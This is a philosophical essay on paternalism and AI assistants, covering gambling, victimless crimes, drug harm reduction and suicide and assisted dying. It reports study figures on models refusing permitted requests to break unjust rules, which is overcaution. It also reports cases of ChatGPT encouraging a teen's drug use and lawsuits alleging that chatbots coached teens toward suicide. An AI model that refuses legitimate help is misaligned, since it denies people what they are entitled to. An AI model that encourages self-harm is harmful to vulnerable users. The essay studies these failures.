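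In a milder example from OpenAI in 2025, a user asks whether to buy stock in a company called Acme. In the approved reply, the assistant says it cannot give direct financial advice, notes that most people do better with broad index funds, and suggests a licensed professional. It then offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against buying. OpenAI rejects a reply that gives only a disclaimer and general remarks about goals and risk tolerance.

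OpenAI bases the rule on the view that licensed professionals should give this kind of advice, not on a belief that the user will choose badly. A company building its own product on the model can also change the rule. So the reply is not clearly paternalistic, and the remark about index funds is useful to someone who is undecided. The remark would be less appropriate for a user who has already decided and asks the assistant to buy fifty shares through her brokerage account. The assistant could tell her once if the order would put most of her savings into one company, and then place the order.

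### Compulsion and design

Wanting to stop and repeatedly failing is a better sign of compulsive gambling than losing money, since most gamblers lose. Leonard would let others overrule a short-term desire that conflicts with a long-term one, and compares this to Odysseus at the mast. But Leonard also describes Sarah, who has long wanted to go bungee jumping and is terrified once she steps onto the platform. Leonard's rule seems to allow the instructor to push her off. Odysseus had ordered his crew to ignore his later pleas, whereas Sarah has told nobody to ignore her if she changes her mind. An assistant should therefore look for an earlier instruction of this kind before it treats the older desire as the user's real decision.

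The way a seller designs a product can also undermine a buyer's choice. The editor who interviewed Conly for Jacobin calls betting apps a "scourge" on young men's finances and mental health, and notes that they let people gamble anywhere and at any hour. Convenience alone doesn't make a bet involuntary, just as a shop that never closes doesn't make its customers' purchases involuntary. But some slot machines play a winning tune when they pay back 20p on a £1 stake, and a player who takes this for a win doesn't realise she has lost 80p. Other designs don't deceive the player but reach her when she is least able to refuse, as when an app sends a free bet at midnight to someone who has just lost her wages.

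Conly could support banning such apps if they do more harm than good. Feinberg and Ripstein have reason to regulate the seller first, because a law against misleading machines takes no decision away from the player. An assistant can similarly help the player by adding up her deposits and withdrawals for the year, totals the app may not make easy to find. A betting company has a motive to keep its assistant from doing this, so users could rely on that help only if a rule from outside the company required it.

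Suppose a man writes late at night that he has lost £4,000 betting this month, has tried twice to stop, and needs a tip for tomorrow's races to win it back. The assistant should tell him that it has no tip likely to recover the money, and that betting more to make up losses is a common sign of a gambling problem. It has good reason not to pick a horse that night, because he himself has said he wants to stop.

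It can also tell him about GAMSTOP, a free British scheme that lets people bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. He can't cancel the ban early, even if he is calm and sober when he asks. Feinberg can explain this as the gambler using his authority over his own future. A Kantian can accept the ban too, even though she thought a clear-headed climber could release her assistant from a promise to hold her to a turn-back time. Nobody owed the gambler a bet, so a website that refuses one takes nothing that belongs to him.

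## Illegal acts that harm nobody else

Parachuting, boxing and betting are legal in many countries, so an assistant that helps with them usually has to consider only the safety of the user and other people. It also has to consider the law when a woman who lives alone wants to grow two cannabis plants on her windowsill, for her own use, in a country that forbids it. She endangers nobody else, and on Feinberg's test the decision is hers. The government may say that it forbids the plants to protect her, which is hard paternalism, or because getting high is wrong, which legal moralists think can be reason enough for a ban.

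### Devlin, Hart and Feinberg

The modern dispute over legal moralism began in 1957, when a British committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended that the criminal law stop punishing men for consensual sex with each other in private, because some private morality was "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, a judge, disagreed in a 1959 lecture, later published in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He argued that shared moral beliefs hold a society together just as its political institutions do, so a society may punish immorality for the same reason it may punish subversion. Feinberg, in *Social Philosophy*, quotes Devlin's claim that suppressing vice is "as much the law's business as the suppression of subversive activities".

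Devlin thought the law should tolerate as much as society could bear. He would punish conduct only when an ordinary juror would feel something close to disgust at it, not just because most people disapproved of it.

As Feinberg points out, this is an argument about harm, since Devlin thinks immorality damages society. It therefore needs evidence of the damage. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Devlin had none, and compared him to the emperor Justinian, who believed homosexuality caused earthquakes. In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), Hart agreed that a society needs some shared morality but denied that it must keep its current one. Parliament followed Wolfenden's advice for England and Wales in 1967, and society there did not collapse.

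Devlin replied that a morality can change even while the law protects it, because reformers who are willing to go to prison prove their sincerity and eventually the law gives way. Mill had already called a similar test for religious reformers wasteful and ungenerous. Feinberg adds that the comparison with subversion fails. Subversion means changing a government by forbidden methods, such as bribery or assassination, when a constitution provides permitted ones, but morality has no constitution. If there are fair and unfair ways to change people's moral beliefs, argument and example are fair and force is unfair. A state that jails people for harmless vices is therefore using the unfair method.

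Some moralists hold that the world is simply better without wickedness, whether or not it damages society. Feinberg answers that punishment can seem to put things right when a crime has a victim, but that it is unclear what this would mean when there is none. He also thinks enforcement would be far too intrusive, because the police would have to look into locked bedrooms to catch anyone. AI assistants differ from the police in that people tell them what they do in private. If every assistant refused to help with private offences, a law that the police hardly ever enforce would start to affect people in their own homes without a search warrant.

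An act with no human victim can still do harm. Feinberg imagines a man who tortures dogs to death every night in a house at the centre of his own remote ranch. Feinberg thinks the law can rightly stop him for the sake of the dogs, which have an interest in not suffering cruelty.

Feinberg treats the question most fully in *Harmless Wrongdoing*, where he concedes more to the moralists. He grants that some things are evil although they wrong nobody, and calls some of these evils "free-floating" because they don't set back anyone's interests. One of his examples is crushing a beetle in the wild for no reason. He also grants that preventing such an evil can be a reason for a ban, but doubts that it is ever strong enough. Punishing someone for a harmless wrong gives her a grievance, and nobody would have one if the state left her alone.

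This concession hardly affects the case of the woman with the cannabis plants. Even someone who thinks getting high is slightly wrong would have to show that the wrong outweighs her authority over how she spends her evenings.

### Wrong or only illegal

An assistant might refuse to help with a victimless offence because the act is wrong or because it is illegal. A change in the law can remove the second reason overnight and leave the first in place. For example, an Act legalised private sex between men over twenty-one in England and Wales on 27 July 1967. Suppose a man asked an assistant that summer to help him invite another man to stay the night. An assistant that refused in June because the sex was a crime should help in August, but one that refused because it thought the sex immoral should still refuse.

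A company that refused on moral grounds would be enforcing morality on its users, as Devlin wanted the state to do. OpenAI wants to avoid something similar, and says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that follows the law instead leaves the judgement to a legislature, but it then enforces whatever the legislature decided, including the bans on consensual gay sex that more than sixty countries still have.

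Helping with a crime is usually wrong because the crime is wrong, as when a getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery. If the woman wrongs nobody by growing her plants, her helper isn't taking part in a wrong, and any duty to refuse must come from the law itself.

The best argument for such a duty appeals to democracy. People disagree about drugs, and a vote gives each of them an equal say. An assistant that helps users get around the result puts its maker's opinion above the voters'. Feinberg could reply that voters can decide only matters that belong to them, just as other members of the United Nations could not set Peru's budget by outvoting Peru. But people also disagree about which matters belong to one person alone, and it is hard to see why an AI company should make the final decision about that.

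The case is more awkward for a Kantian. Under Ripstein's principle, the state has no ground for banning the plants, but Kant told subjects to obey whoever has authority over them in anything that does not conflict with "inner morality". Morality doesn't require anyone to grow cannabis, so Kant would probably have told her to obey the ban. People who weigh sovereignty against other interests can count respect for law as one of those interests, and give it less weight when the police stopped enforcing a rule decades ago.

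Companies also have a more practical reason to refuse. In England a person who intentionally assists an offence can be guilty of a crime, and nobody can reasonably expect a company to risk prosecution to help one user commit a minor offence. The risk is greater for more serious offences, such as assisting a suicide in many countries. But this is a reason to refuse only help that creates a real legal risk for the company, and explaining what the ban covers or what the usual penalty is doesn't create one.

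The law also differs from place to place. Germany has let adults grow up to three cannabis plants at home since 2024, while Singapore can punish its citizens for using cannabis even when they are abroad. An assistant often doesn't know which country a user is in, and if it applied the strictest law to everyone, it would refuse to help a Berliner with something that is legal in Germany. It can reasonably ask where she lives, because the answer changes the advice. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI promised to be open with ChatGPT users when it significantly changes its models' behaviour because of local law, especially where fundamental rights are at stake.

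The penalty is also a danger to the user, whatever the assistant thinks of the ban. If she is in the country on a visa, a conviction for two plants might end her right to stay. The assistant should tell her this once and clearly, as it would warn a climber about avalanches.

### "Blind Refusal"

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether language models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They had a Google model write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. Requests to break sound rules served as a control. In the others, the rule didn't deserve obedience in that case, because the authority had no right to make it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to be an exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords, churches and employers.

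Automated checks removed requests for help with forgery, because a model could refuse those for an independent reason. They also removed cases in which a politically moderate person would not immediately see the injustice. The researchers sent the remaining requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 classified the replies with the model names withheld. A reply counted as help only if it gave the user something she could use to get round the rule, so a sympathetic answer that suggested a lawyer counted as a refusal.

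By this standard, the models refused 75.4% of the time when the rule was defeated. They helped the other 24.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% when the rule was sound. More than half of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous elsewhere, such as how to get past a lock. Without those requests, the refusal rate was still 59.6%. The table shows how often four of the models helped.

| Model | Sound rule | Defeated rule | Sound rule, no dangerous knowledge | Defeated rule, no dangerous knowledge |
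|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 61.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 38.8% | 4.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 33.1% | 1.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0% | 9.7% | 0% | 18.8% |

Grok-4 helped most often with requests to break defeated rules, but it also helped with a third of the requests to break sound ones. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive than the other models and no more discerning. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about defeated rules. Grok-4 still has a larger gap between its rates of helping with defeated and sound rules than any GPT-5.4 model does. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the largest gap, 60 percentage points, when no dangerous knowledge is involved.

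The word "blind" fits only some of the refusals. In 57.5% of replies about defeated rules, the model considered whether the rule deserved compliance, and often it then refused anyway. In about 14% of replies about defeated rules, averaged across the 18 configurations, the model refused without considering this or mentioning any separate harm. Pattison and colleagues count these refusals as purely rule-blind. The true share is probably higher, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too readily credited models with thinking about the rule or citing a harm.

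Some of the other refusals look defensible. In one case, a youth counsellor at a church wants to delete a record showing that a boy is gay, because the elders would tell the boy's violent father. Claude Opus 4.6 refused. One can disagree with that answer, but it took account of the consequences, warning that missing records could hurt the boy's case if the abuse came to light later.

The results provide little evidence about victimless offences in particular. Only 256 of the 1,290 requests concern rules made by governments or international bodies. Pattison and colleagues labelled each case for harm to others, but they do not break down the results by that label. Three of their 34 kinds of defeat are victimless, with examples that include crossing an empty street against the rules at two in the morning and driving on a private rural road without a seat belt. These belong to the family of justified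 exceptions, which models helped least with of the four families, at 22.7%. But that family also includes whistleblowing and civil disobedience, so the figure can't show how models treat victimless offences.

The way the study screened its cases also makes it a poor guide to drug laws. The researchers had a model reject any case in which a libertarian and a communitarian would disagree about whether the rule was unjust, and the two would certainly disagree about a ban on cannabis. The study therefore measures refusals where the injustice is plain, and Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure contested cases.

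Their broader worry does apply to contested rules. People used to learn how to get around bad rules from public forums, where each answer stayed up for the next person. If users ask assistants instead, and the assistants refuse, fewer public answers will accumulate.

### OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells its models not to facilitate or encourage "illicit behavior", with no exception for offences that harm nobody else. Neither users nor developers can override this rule. If a user reveals an illicit intention, the model should refuse even information that it would give in another context, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement".

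The argument that an assistant should refuse because helping implies endorsement is weak. An assistant can plan a solo winter climb without recommending it, or write a resignation letter while thinking the user is making a mistake. If helping always meant endorsing, an assistant could never defer to a decision it thought unwise. The argument is stronger for a robbery, but the harm to the victim is already enough reason to refuse.

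OpenAI allows its models to state neutral facts about the law and the likely consequences of breaking it. They may describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms but must never give a recipe. They may also translate a user's question into German when it asks whether weed is legal and where to get it. OpenAI reasons that translating a user's own words adds little risk, since many other tools could do it.

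The rule is also hard to reconcile with another promise in the same edition, that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" from OpenAI's models. Someone who asks in the abstract why two drugs are dangerous together will probably get an answer. But if she says she is about to take them, she has revealed an illicit intention, and under the rule she may get less help even though she needs the warning more.

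OpenAI revised the Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rule in their summary of the August revision. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision left the company's red lines unchanged but put more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" in explaining what its unbreakable rules are for. He thinks this is a change for the worse. The October revision suggests that the rule has survived in some form, and perhaps that legality now counts for more. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". That is reasonable if it means that users remain responsible for obeying the law.

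### Personal drug use

Suppose a woman at a festival tells an assistant that she has bought ecstasy pills, plans to take one that night, and wants to know how to stay safe. She is an adult, she won't be driving, and nobody depends on her.

Hart thought that laws against selling drugs could be meant to protect buyers from themselves, so he would not have called the ban on her pills legal moralism. He accepted some paternalism of this kind. Feinberg would reject protecting her from herself as a reason too if her choice is voluntary enough, but he might doubt that it is if she is addicted and has tried to stop, as with the gambler chasing his losses. There is also a better argument that drugs concern other people, since her money may have gone to a violent gang. That is a reason not to help her buy more, but it doesn't justify withholding information about the pills she already has.

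The usual argument for answering her is what public health workers call harm reduction. Some people will take drugs whatever anyone tells them, and it is better that they survive. This argument does not depend on sovereignty, so even someone who thinks the state should ban ecstasy can accept it. In 2011 Brandon Marshall and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that overdose deaths within 500 metres of Vancouver's supervised injecting site fell by 35% after it opened, compared with 9% in the rest of the city.

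Safety advice can discourage people from taking drugs, although the usual objection is that it makes drugs seem safe and encourages their use. The criminologist Fiona Measham studied a drug-testing service at an English festival in 2016 and found that about one sample in five was not what the seller had claimed. Around two thirds of the people who learned this about their own sample handed over more of their drugs for disposal, because they had decided to take one drug and didn't want another. The service told them what was in their drugs and left the decision to them, as the sovereignty views require.

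An assistant can do some of the same work. It can tell the woman that pills vary widely in strength and content, that a testing service may be on site, and that mixing drugs with each other or with alcohol makes them much more dangerous. It can suggest that she stay with friends who know what she has taken, and tell her which symptoms mean she needs an ambulance. This advice doesn't help her obtain the drug, and it is useful whether or not she changes her mind.

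The assistant should not tell her how much to take, because it may get the answer wrong. Kaixuan Wang and colleagues (2025) built *HRIPBench*, a set of 2,160 questions that tests models on the limits of safe use, quantities and the risks of combining drugs. They found that leading models struggled to answer accurately and sometimes gave answers that could seriously endanger people. Companies have since released better models, but even a model that answered every such question correctly could not identify what was in her pill. The assistant should tell her this, so that she doesn't mistake its silence about quantities for reassurance.

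In January 2026 SFGate reported that a 19-year-old in California had died in May 2025 after taking alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. He had been asking ChatGPT about drugs for about eighteen months. At first it refused to advise him on kratom, but later it suggested amounts and encouraged him. If his family sued over the advice, they would have to show that it contributed to his death, and a transcript alone might not prove that.

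A firmer refusal might have saved him, or he might have looked for the same amounts elsewhere. But the early refusals did not stop him from using drugs, and the later answers gave him information along with encouragement, and no version of harm reduction recommends encouragement. A rule based on legality would also have focused on the wrong dangers. Kratom was legal in most of California and adults drink alcohol legally every day, but the combination made the evening so dangerous.

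If the woman at the festival writes again to say that her friend has taken the same pills and won't wake up, the assistant should tell her to call an ambulance before it says anything else. She may hesitate because she is afraid of the police, so the assistant can add that most American states protect callers from some drug charges.

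## Suicide and assisted dying

Suicide differs from most decisions because it leaves nobody who can reconsider it. A climber who survives can give up climbing, and a gambler who has lost his savings can still decide what to do next. If a person's authority over her own life is absolute, it seems to include ending that life, yet doing so destroys the person whose authority was the reason not to interfere.

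Requests that mention dying differ too much for an assistant to answer them all the same way. A 24-year-old man whose girlfriend left him a week ago might write at three in the morning that he wants to die. A 71-year-old woman in Oregon who has cancer and perhaps four months to live might ask whether state law would let a doctor help her die.

### A choice that ends the chooser

Some people argue that nobody may choose to die, because nobody can give away the right to life. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, replied that giving up one's life is different from giving up one's right to it. A woman who gives away everything she owns has used her right to property and can acquire more tomorrow. Likewise, a patient who asks to die is using her right to life, and she can change her mind until the end. She would give up the right only if she signed a contract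 letting somebody kill her whenever he liked.

Feinberg set limits on this right. He thought most people have a duty not to kill themselves because others rely on them. He also let others interfere long enough to find out whether the choice is "genuinely voluntary, hence truly mine". But in *Harm to Self* he held that if the decision is primarily self-regarding, only its voluntariness counts, so the person does not have to be in pain or close to death.

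Besides his rule against using oneself as a mere means, Kant gave another objection to suicide in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. A person who kills herself removes "the subject of morality" from the world, as far as she can, and he thought nobody could have the authority to cancel all her own duties at once. He was less sure about particular cases, and left open whether a man with rabies does wrong if he kills himself to avoid harming others in his madness. Even where suicide is wrong, Kant's theory gives the neighbours no more right to use force than they had against the solitary drinker.

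The American philosopher David Velleman (1999) builds on Kant's idea in *A Right of Self-Termination?*. He accepts that others should generally defer to a person about what is good for her, including whether her life is worth living. But he argues that what is good for her matters only because she matters, so benefits to her, or relief from harm, can never outweigh her own worth. On his view, someone who ends her life because she is no longer getting enough out of it makes the same mistake as someone who sells herself into slavery for a good price. Her own opinion doesn't settle the matter either, since her worth as a person is not her concern alone.

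The philosopher Frances Kamm suggested that pain could become so bad that it overshadowed the value of being a person. Velleman answers that the two can't be weighed against each other. He thinks death may be justified when pain is so unbearable that the patient can no longer care about anything except relief, but only because the pain has already destroyed the patient's dignity as a rational being. By then, he adds, the patient is in "the twilight of his autonomy", so a right to decide for oneself is a poor justification for helping the patient die.

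Velleman is right that a person's good matters only if she matters. It doesn't follow that ending her life for her own sake treats her as worthless. A daughter who hopes her dying father will be spared another week of agony usually hopes this because he matters so much to her. Velleman himself says that respecting people doesn't always mean keeping them alive, which makes it harder to see why a patient who wants to be spared such a week must be treating herself as something that can be traded for relief.

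In *The Philosopher's Brief*, Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues (1996) asked the US Supreme Court to recognise that competent, terminally ill patients have a right to a doctor's help in dying. The six philosophers included John Rawls and Robert Nozick, who agreed on little else in politics. They compared death to the last act of a play, and said people want it to reflect the convictions they have lived by. They argued that a state may check that a patient's decision is informed, stable and free, but may not impose its own view of what makes life valuable.

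They also argued that when the patient wants to die, turning off a ventilator is morally no different from prescribing a lethal drug, since the doctor has the same aim in both cases. A patient can, however, insist that doctors remove a machine from her body, while she has no right to compel anyone to prescribe, only a right to the help of "a willing doctor".

The government's lawyers had warned that some patients would die by mistake. Dworkin and colleagues replied that a ban guarantees far more mistakes of the opposite kind, by forcing competent people to live on in a condition they find intolerable. This is a good reply if the state can detect most of the unfree choices. It is weaker against the worry of a social worker who wrote in The New York Review of Books that her elderly clients already felt like burdens and would feel pressed to "bow out". Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* adds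 that once a patient can choose death, other people may expect her to explain why she is still alive, and declining the offer doesn't remove that expectation.

The court rejected the claimed right 9–0 in June 1997. The New York Review of Books pointed out that five of the six justices who wrote opinions had not ruled out such a right in principle.

### How long a wish to die lasts

If the 24-year-old's wish will probably pass, the case for helping him get through the night is strong. In 2014 Robert Carroll and colleagues combined the results of 177 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. About 1.6% died by suicide within a year and 3.9% within five years. In an earlier review, from 2002, David Owens and colleagues found a figure of around 7% after nine years or more.

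More than nine in ten did not die by suicide, even over long periods. Their risk was still far higher than in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year in Britain.

These studies have two weaknesses as evidence about the wish to die. Some of the patients never meant to die, which lowers the rates. The studies also leave out everyone who died at the first attempt, who may have had the firmest wish to die or may have died by chance. In 2016 Michael Bostwick and colleagues reported on 1,490 people in one Minnesota county, starting from each person's first known attempt. Forty-eight died in that attempt, and 33 of the 1,442 survivors, or 2.3%, later died by suicide.

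The figures show that most survivors did not attempt suicide again, though some may still sometimes wish to be dead. On Feinberg's view, that is enough to justify a delay, because a person who would choose differently a week later may not be choosing voluntarily enough now.

Studies of survivors provide very little evidence about the woman in Oregon, who will die soon whatever she decides. In 1995 Harvey Chochinov and colleagues interviewed 200 terminally ill patients in Canada. Many had occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 17 had a serious and persistent wish to die. When the researchers returned to six patients two weeks later, the wish had weakened in four. Six patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a doctor should ask her more than once whether she wants to die.

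### Whether wanting to die shows incapacity

Ten of Chochinov's 17 patients who wished to die were clinically depressed, compared with about 8% of the other patients. A wish to die is therefore a good reason to look for depression. Some doctors treat the wish itself as proof of depression, and Feinberg spends much of his chapter on death arguing against them.

His main example is Brian Clark's television play *Whose Life Is It Anyway?* (1972). A car accident leaves Ken Harrison, a young sculptor, permanently paralysed from the neck down. After six months' thought he asks to leave hospital, knowing that he will die without treatment. His doctor says Harrison must be unbalanced because he is suicidal. A psychiatrist tells him that his obvious intelligence weakens his case. Harrison complains that this is like the rule in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, under which any pilot sane enough to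 ask to stop flying is too sane to be excused. A hearing is pointless if a sound argument for dying counts against him as much as a bad one.

Feinberg grants that Harrison is severely depressed. But depression may be an accurate response to such a loss, and does not always distort reasoning. It can distract someone from a business deal yet focus his mind on whether to go on living. Feinberg would test the reasoning directly by asking whether Harrison understands his situation, stays consistent and can tell what is relevant. Harrison passes this test. A second psychiatrist then calls his decision competent but wrong, and the judge orders his release.

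Harrison admits that he might one day be happy in hospital, but says he doesn't want to become the person who would be. Many people will find this the weakest point in his case, because people often adapt to a disability better than they expected, and six months after his accident Harrison has little experience to judge from. Feinberg answers that the present Harrison has the right to decide. People who weigh sovereignty against a person's good would probably make him wait longer.

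Real assessments of capacity are less conclusive than the play's. In a 1996 survey by Linda Ganzini and colleagues, only 6% of Oregon psychiatrists were very confident that they could tell in a single meeting whether a mental disorder was impairing the judgement of a patient who asked for help to die. In 2008 Ganzini's team reported on 58 people in Oregon who had asked for that help or contacted a group that advises on it. Eighteen received a prescription, and three of those met the criteria for depression. This suggests that doctors sometimes miss an illness they should have examined, though it does not prove that the three lacked capacity.

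Feinberg also discusses a farmer with a broken neck who had calmly refused further use of a ventilator. When his oxygen fell and he became confused, he asked for one, and his sons wanted the doctors to follow the earlier refusal. Feinberg thinks the doctors should give him the ventilator, because if they wrongly keep him alive they can act differently next time, whereas a wrongful death can't be corrected. He would make an exception only if the same cycle had repeated and the farmer, when lucid, had asked others to ignore his next change of mind.

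An assistant should apply the same asymmetry, without the exception. If a user asks for help staying alive, the assistant should act on that request, even if she said yesterday that she wanted to die, and however confused she sounds.

### What assisted-dying laws require

The laws of four places show how differently legislators have handled these problems.

| Place | Who may ask | Checks on the decision | Minimum wait | Status |
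|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Adults likely to die within six months | Two doctors, who must refer the patient if they suspect impaired judgement | 15 days between spoken requests, unless death is likely sooner | In force since 1997 |
| New York | Adults likely to die within six months | Two doctors, and a psychiatrist or psychologist for every patient | Five days before a pharmacist may fill the prescription | Signed in early 2026, with a six-month delay before taking effect |
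| Canada | Adults with a grievous and incurable condition, but not mental illness alone | Two doctors or nurse practitioners | 90 days if death is not reasonably foreseeable | In force since 2016, widened in 2021 |
| Netherlands | People whose suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement, including from mental illness | Two doctors, and a review committee after the death | None fixed | In force since 2002 |

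Dworkin and colleagues asked the court to strike down New York's ban on assisted suicide. Canada's Parliament voted in 2024 to wait until March 2027 before extending assisted dying to people whose only condition is a mental illness. Helping someone to die is still a crime in England and Wales, although the House of Commons voted in June 2025 for a bill that would allow it for some terminally ill adults.

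None of these laws fully adopts Feinberg's view. He would drop the requirement of terminal illness, and he would not make a competent patient show that her suffering is unbearable, as Dutch law does. Dworkin and colleagues allowed that a state might turn away people who are not terminally ill, on the ground that most of them would later be grateful. Velleman thinks a Kantian can also defend the six-month limit, because only a dying patient is losing her dignity irretrievably.

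All these laws also require more than one person to examine the request before anyone acts on it. Feinberg explains why this matters when he criticises the philosopher James Rachels's proposal that courts accept mercy killing as a defence to murder. Under that rule, a son who helped his mother to die would learn only at his trial whether her consent had been good enough.

### Letting software judge capacity

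Philip Nitschke, an Australian campaigner and former doctor, wants to take doctors out of assisted dying. In December 2021 he told SWI swissinfo.ch, a Swiss public news service, that he hoped to remove psychiatric review and develop an AI system to assess mental capacity. News agencies reported in September 2024 that Swiss police had detained several people after a woman died using equipment his organisation had developed.

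A published test has some merit. It would apply the same standard to everyone, and Harrison would not be turned away just because his choice seemed unthinkable. Psychiatrists disagree, and Ganzini's survey suggests that many doubt their own judgement.

But mistakes in this test would be unusually one-sided, because a competent person who fails by mistake can complain, appeal or see a doctor, while someone who passes by mistake may die. Suppose 100 people who lack capacity take the test, and it correctly fails 95 of them. If those who fail can retake it, and each attempt gives them a separate 5% chance of passing, about 40 of the 100 will have passed after ten attempts.

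An assessor also has to establish more than capacity. A doctor can ask the patient's son to leave the room, notice that her painkillers aren't working, and come back on a better day. A program that assesses her through questions on a screen can't detect who is sitting beside her. Software might reasonably help a doctor by flagging an inconsistent answer or a missed symptom of depression, but it should not give permission for an assisted death.

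### How assistants respond now

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists self-harm instructions among the requests where respecting a user's autonomy conflicts directly with preventing harm. It resolves the conflict by forbidding the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. When a user says he is thinking of ending his life, OpenAI wants the model to respond warmly, tell him he doesn't have to face this alone, and give him a crisis line. The spec marks a reply as a violation if it says only that the model can't help and that he should see a professional.

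OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published the same month, estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that expert evaluations found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Even experts dispute what a good reply is, since the clinicians who graded such replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

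Gülen's *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play* (2025) describes wrongful-death suits by several families against OpenAI, pending in December 2025, which allege that ChatGPT coached teenagers towards suicide or responded badly when they mentioned it. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that the company has denied the allegations over the death of Adam Raine, who was 16. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several similar suits. These disputes are a weak test of the three sovereignty positions, because none of the positions gives a 16-year-old in crisis the final say over his own death.

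Refusals can also harm people. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had met a refusal. Both groups rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 4.07 among professionals and 3.64 among users, and the two groups together rated the effects as worse in the first few hours (3.49) than over the long term (4.07). Opinions varied widely, and the researchers drew most of their examples from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so the averages can't show how refusals affect people in general. They do suggest that a refusal is hardest on people soon after they receive it, when someone in a crisis is least able to cope with it.

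Better wording may soften a refusal. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) prompted an open model to refuse dangerous requests in four steps: acknowledge the person and gently decline, suggest something calming to do now, name a source of help, and close with a hopeful remark. On 500 test prompts about suicide, drugs, violence and similar subjects, the model's average score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Another model scored the replies, and no distressed person read them. When the researchers instead trained the model to follow this pattern, it referred people to help almost every time but responded less well to what they had said. Such a model could easily answer the Oregon woman's question about state law with a crisis number and a breathing exercise.

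### Discussing the law without helping anyone die

An assistant can answer her by explaining who qualifies in Oregon, how the two requests work, and that she may stop at any point. It can also help her write to her oncologist, prepare questions about hospice care and pain relief, and work out how to tell her children. It should not describe any way of ending a life, help her obtain anything for that purpose, or tell her that she has the mental capacity to make the decision. If she qualifies, her doctors will handle these matters after examining her.

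An AI assistant should also wait for a patient to raise assisted dying. New Zealand's law forbids health practitioners to bring it up first, and an assistant has an even better reason to wait, because if a lonely patient mentions her pain and a chatbot replies that she could apply to die, she may take this as advice.

Local law can complicate even a factual conversation. Australian federal law makes it a crime to use the phone or internet to counsel suicide, and in 2023 a federal judge ruled that the ban covers assisted dying, although every state allows it. A company may need legal advice on what its assistant can say to Australian users, but reciting a state's published criteria is very different from urging someone to seek assisted dying.

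Feinberg's position best supports an assistant that speaks frankly about the law but always refuses to help with suicide. He thinks a competent person may choose to die and that a willing helper may assist her. But he also accepts rejecting a whole class of requests when nobody can reliably pick out the voluntary ones. For example, he would refuse all requests from prisoners because prisons are so coercive, even though some prisoners may freely want to die. An assistant that knows a stranger only through typed messages also can't reliably tell whether her request is voluntary, and a mistake would be permanent. It can refuse for that reason without claiming that nobody could competently make the request. It can still tell her about the law without proof that her choice is voluntary, since doctors have to examine her before anything happens.

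Velleman would also refuse, but because he thinks assisting a wrongful act is wrong in itself. He isn't sure he would stop a suicide by force merely because it was immoral. His view firmly supports the refusal, but it could also make an assistant reluctant to help the woman write to her doctor if her reason is that she no longer finds life worth living. People who weigh sovereignty against other interests can reach the same rule as Feinberg, because death is the gravest harm and the assistant has so little evidence. But their approach protects less well than his against going further, because it would give them a reason to hide the law from patients if hiding it saved enough lives.

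The rule has a drawback under all three positions. A man like Harrison, who lives where no law allows anyone to help him die, may be entirely competent and still get no help from the assistant in carrying out his decision. The assistant can still talk honestly with him about wanting to die, tell him what treatment he may lawfully refuse, and put him in touch with a lawyer or a palliative care team.

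The assistant has no reason to discuss assisted dying with the 24-year-old. It should ask him directly whether he is in danger now, keep talking with him, and help him reach a friend, an ambulance or a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland. Feinberg's exception for finding out whether a choice is voluntary covers all of this.

If the woman writes one night that the pain is unbearable and she can't wait for the second doctor, she is in a crisis too, and her earlier questions about the law don't make this a settled decision. The assistant should tell her that it won't help her end her life, ask whether she is safe and whether anyone is with her, and help her call the hospice's night nurse, who may be able to bring the pain under control before morning.
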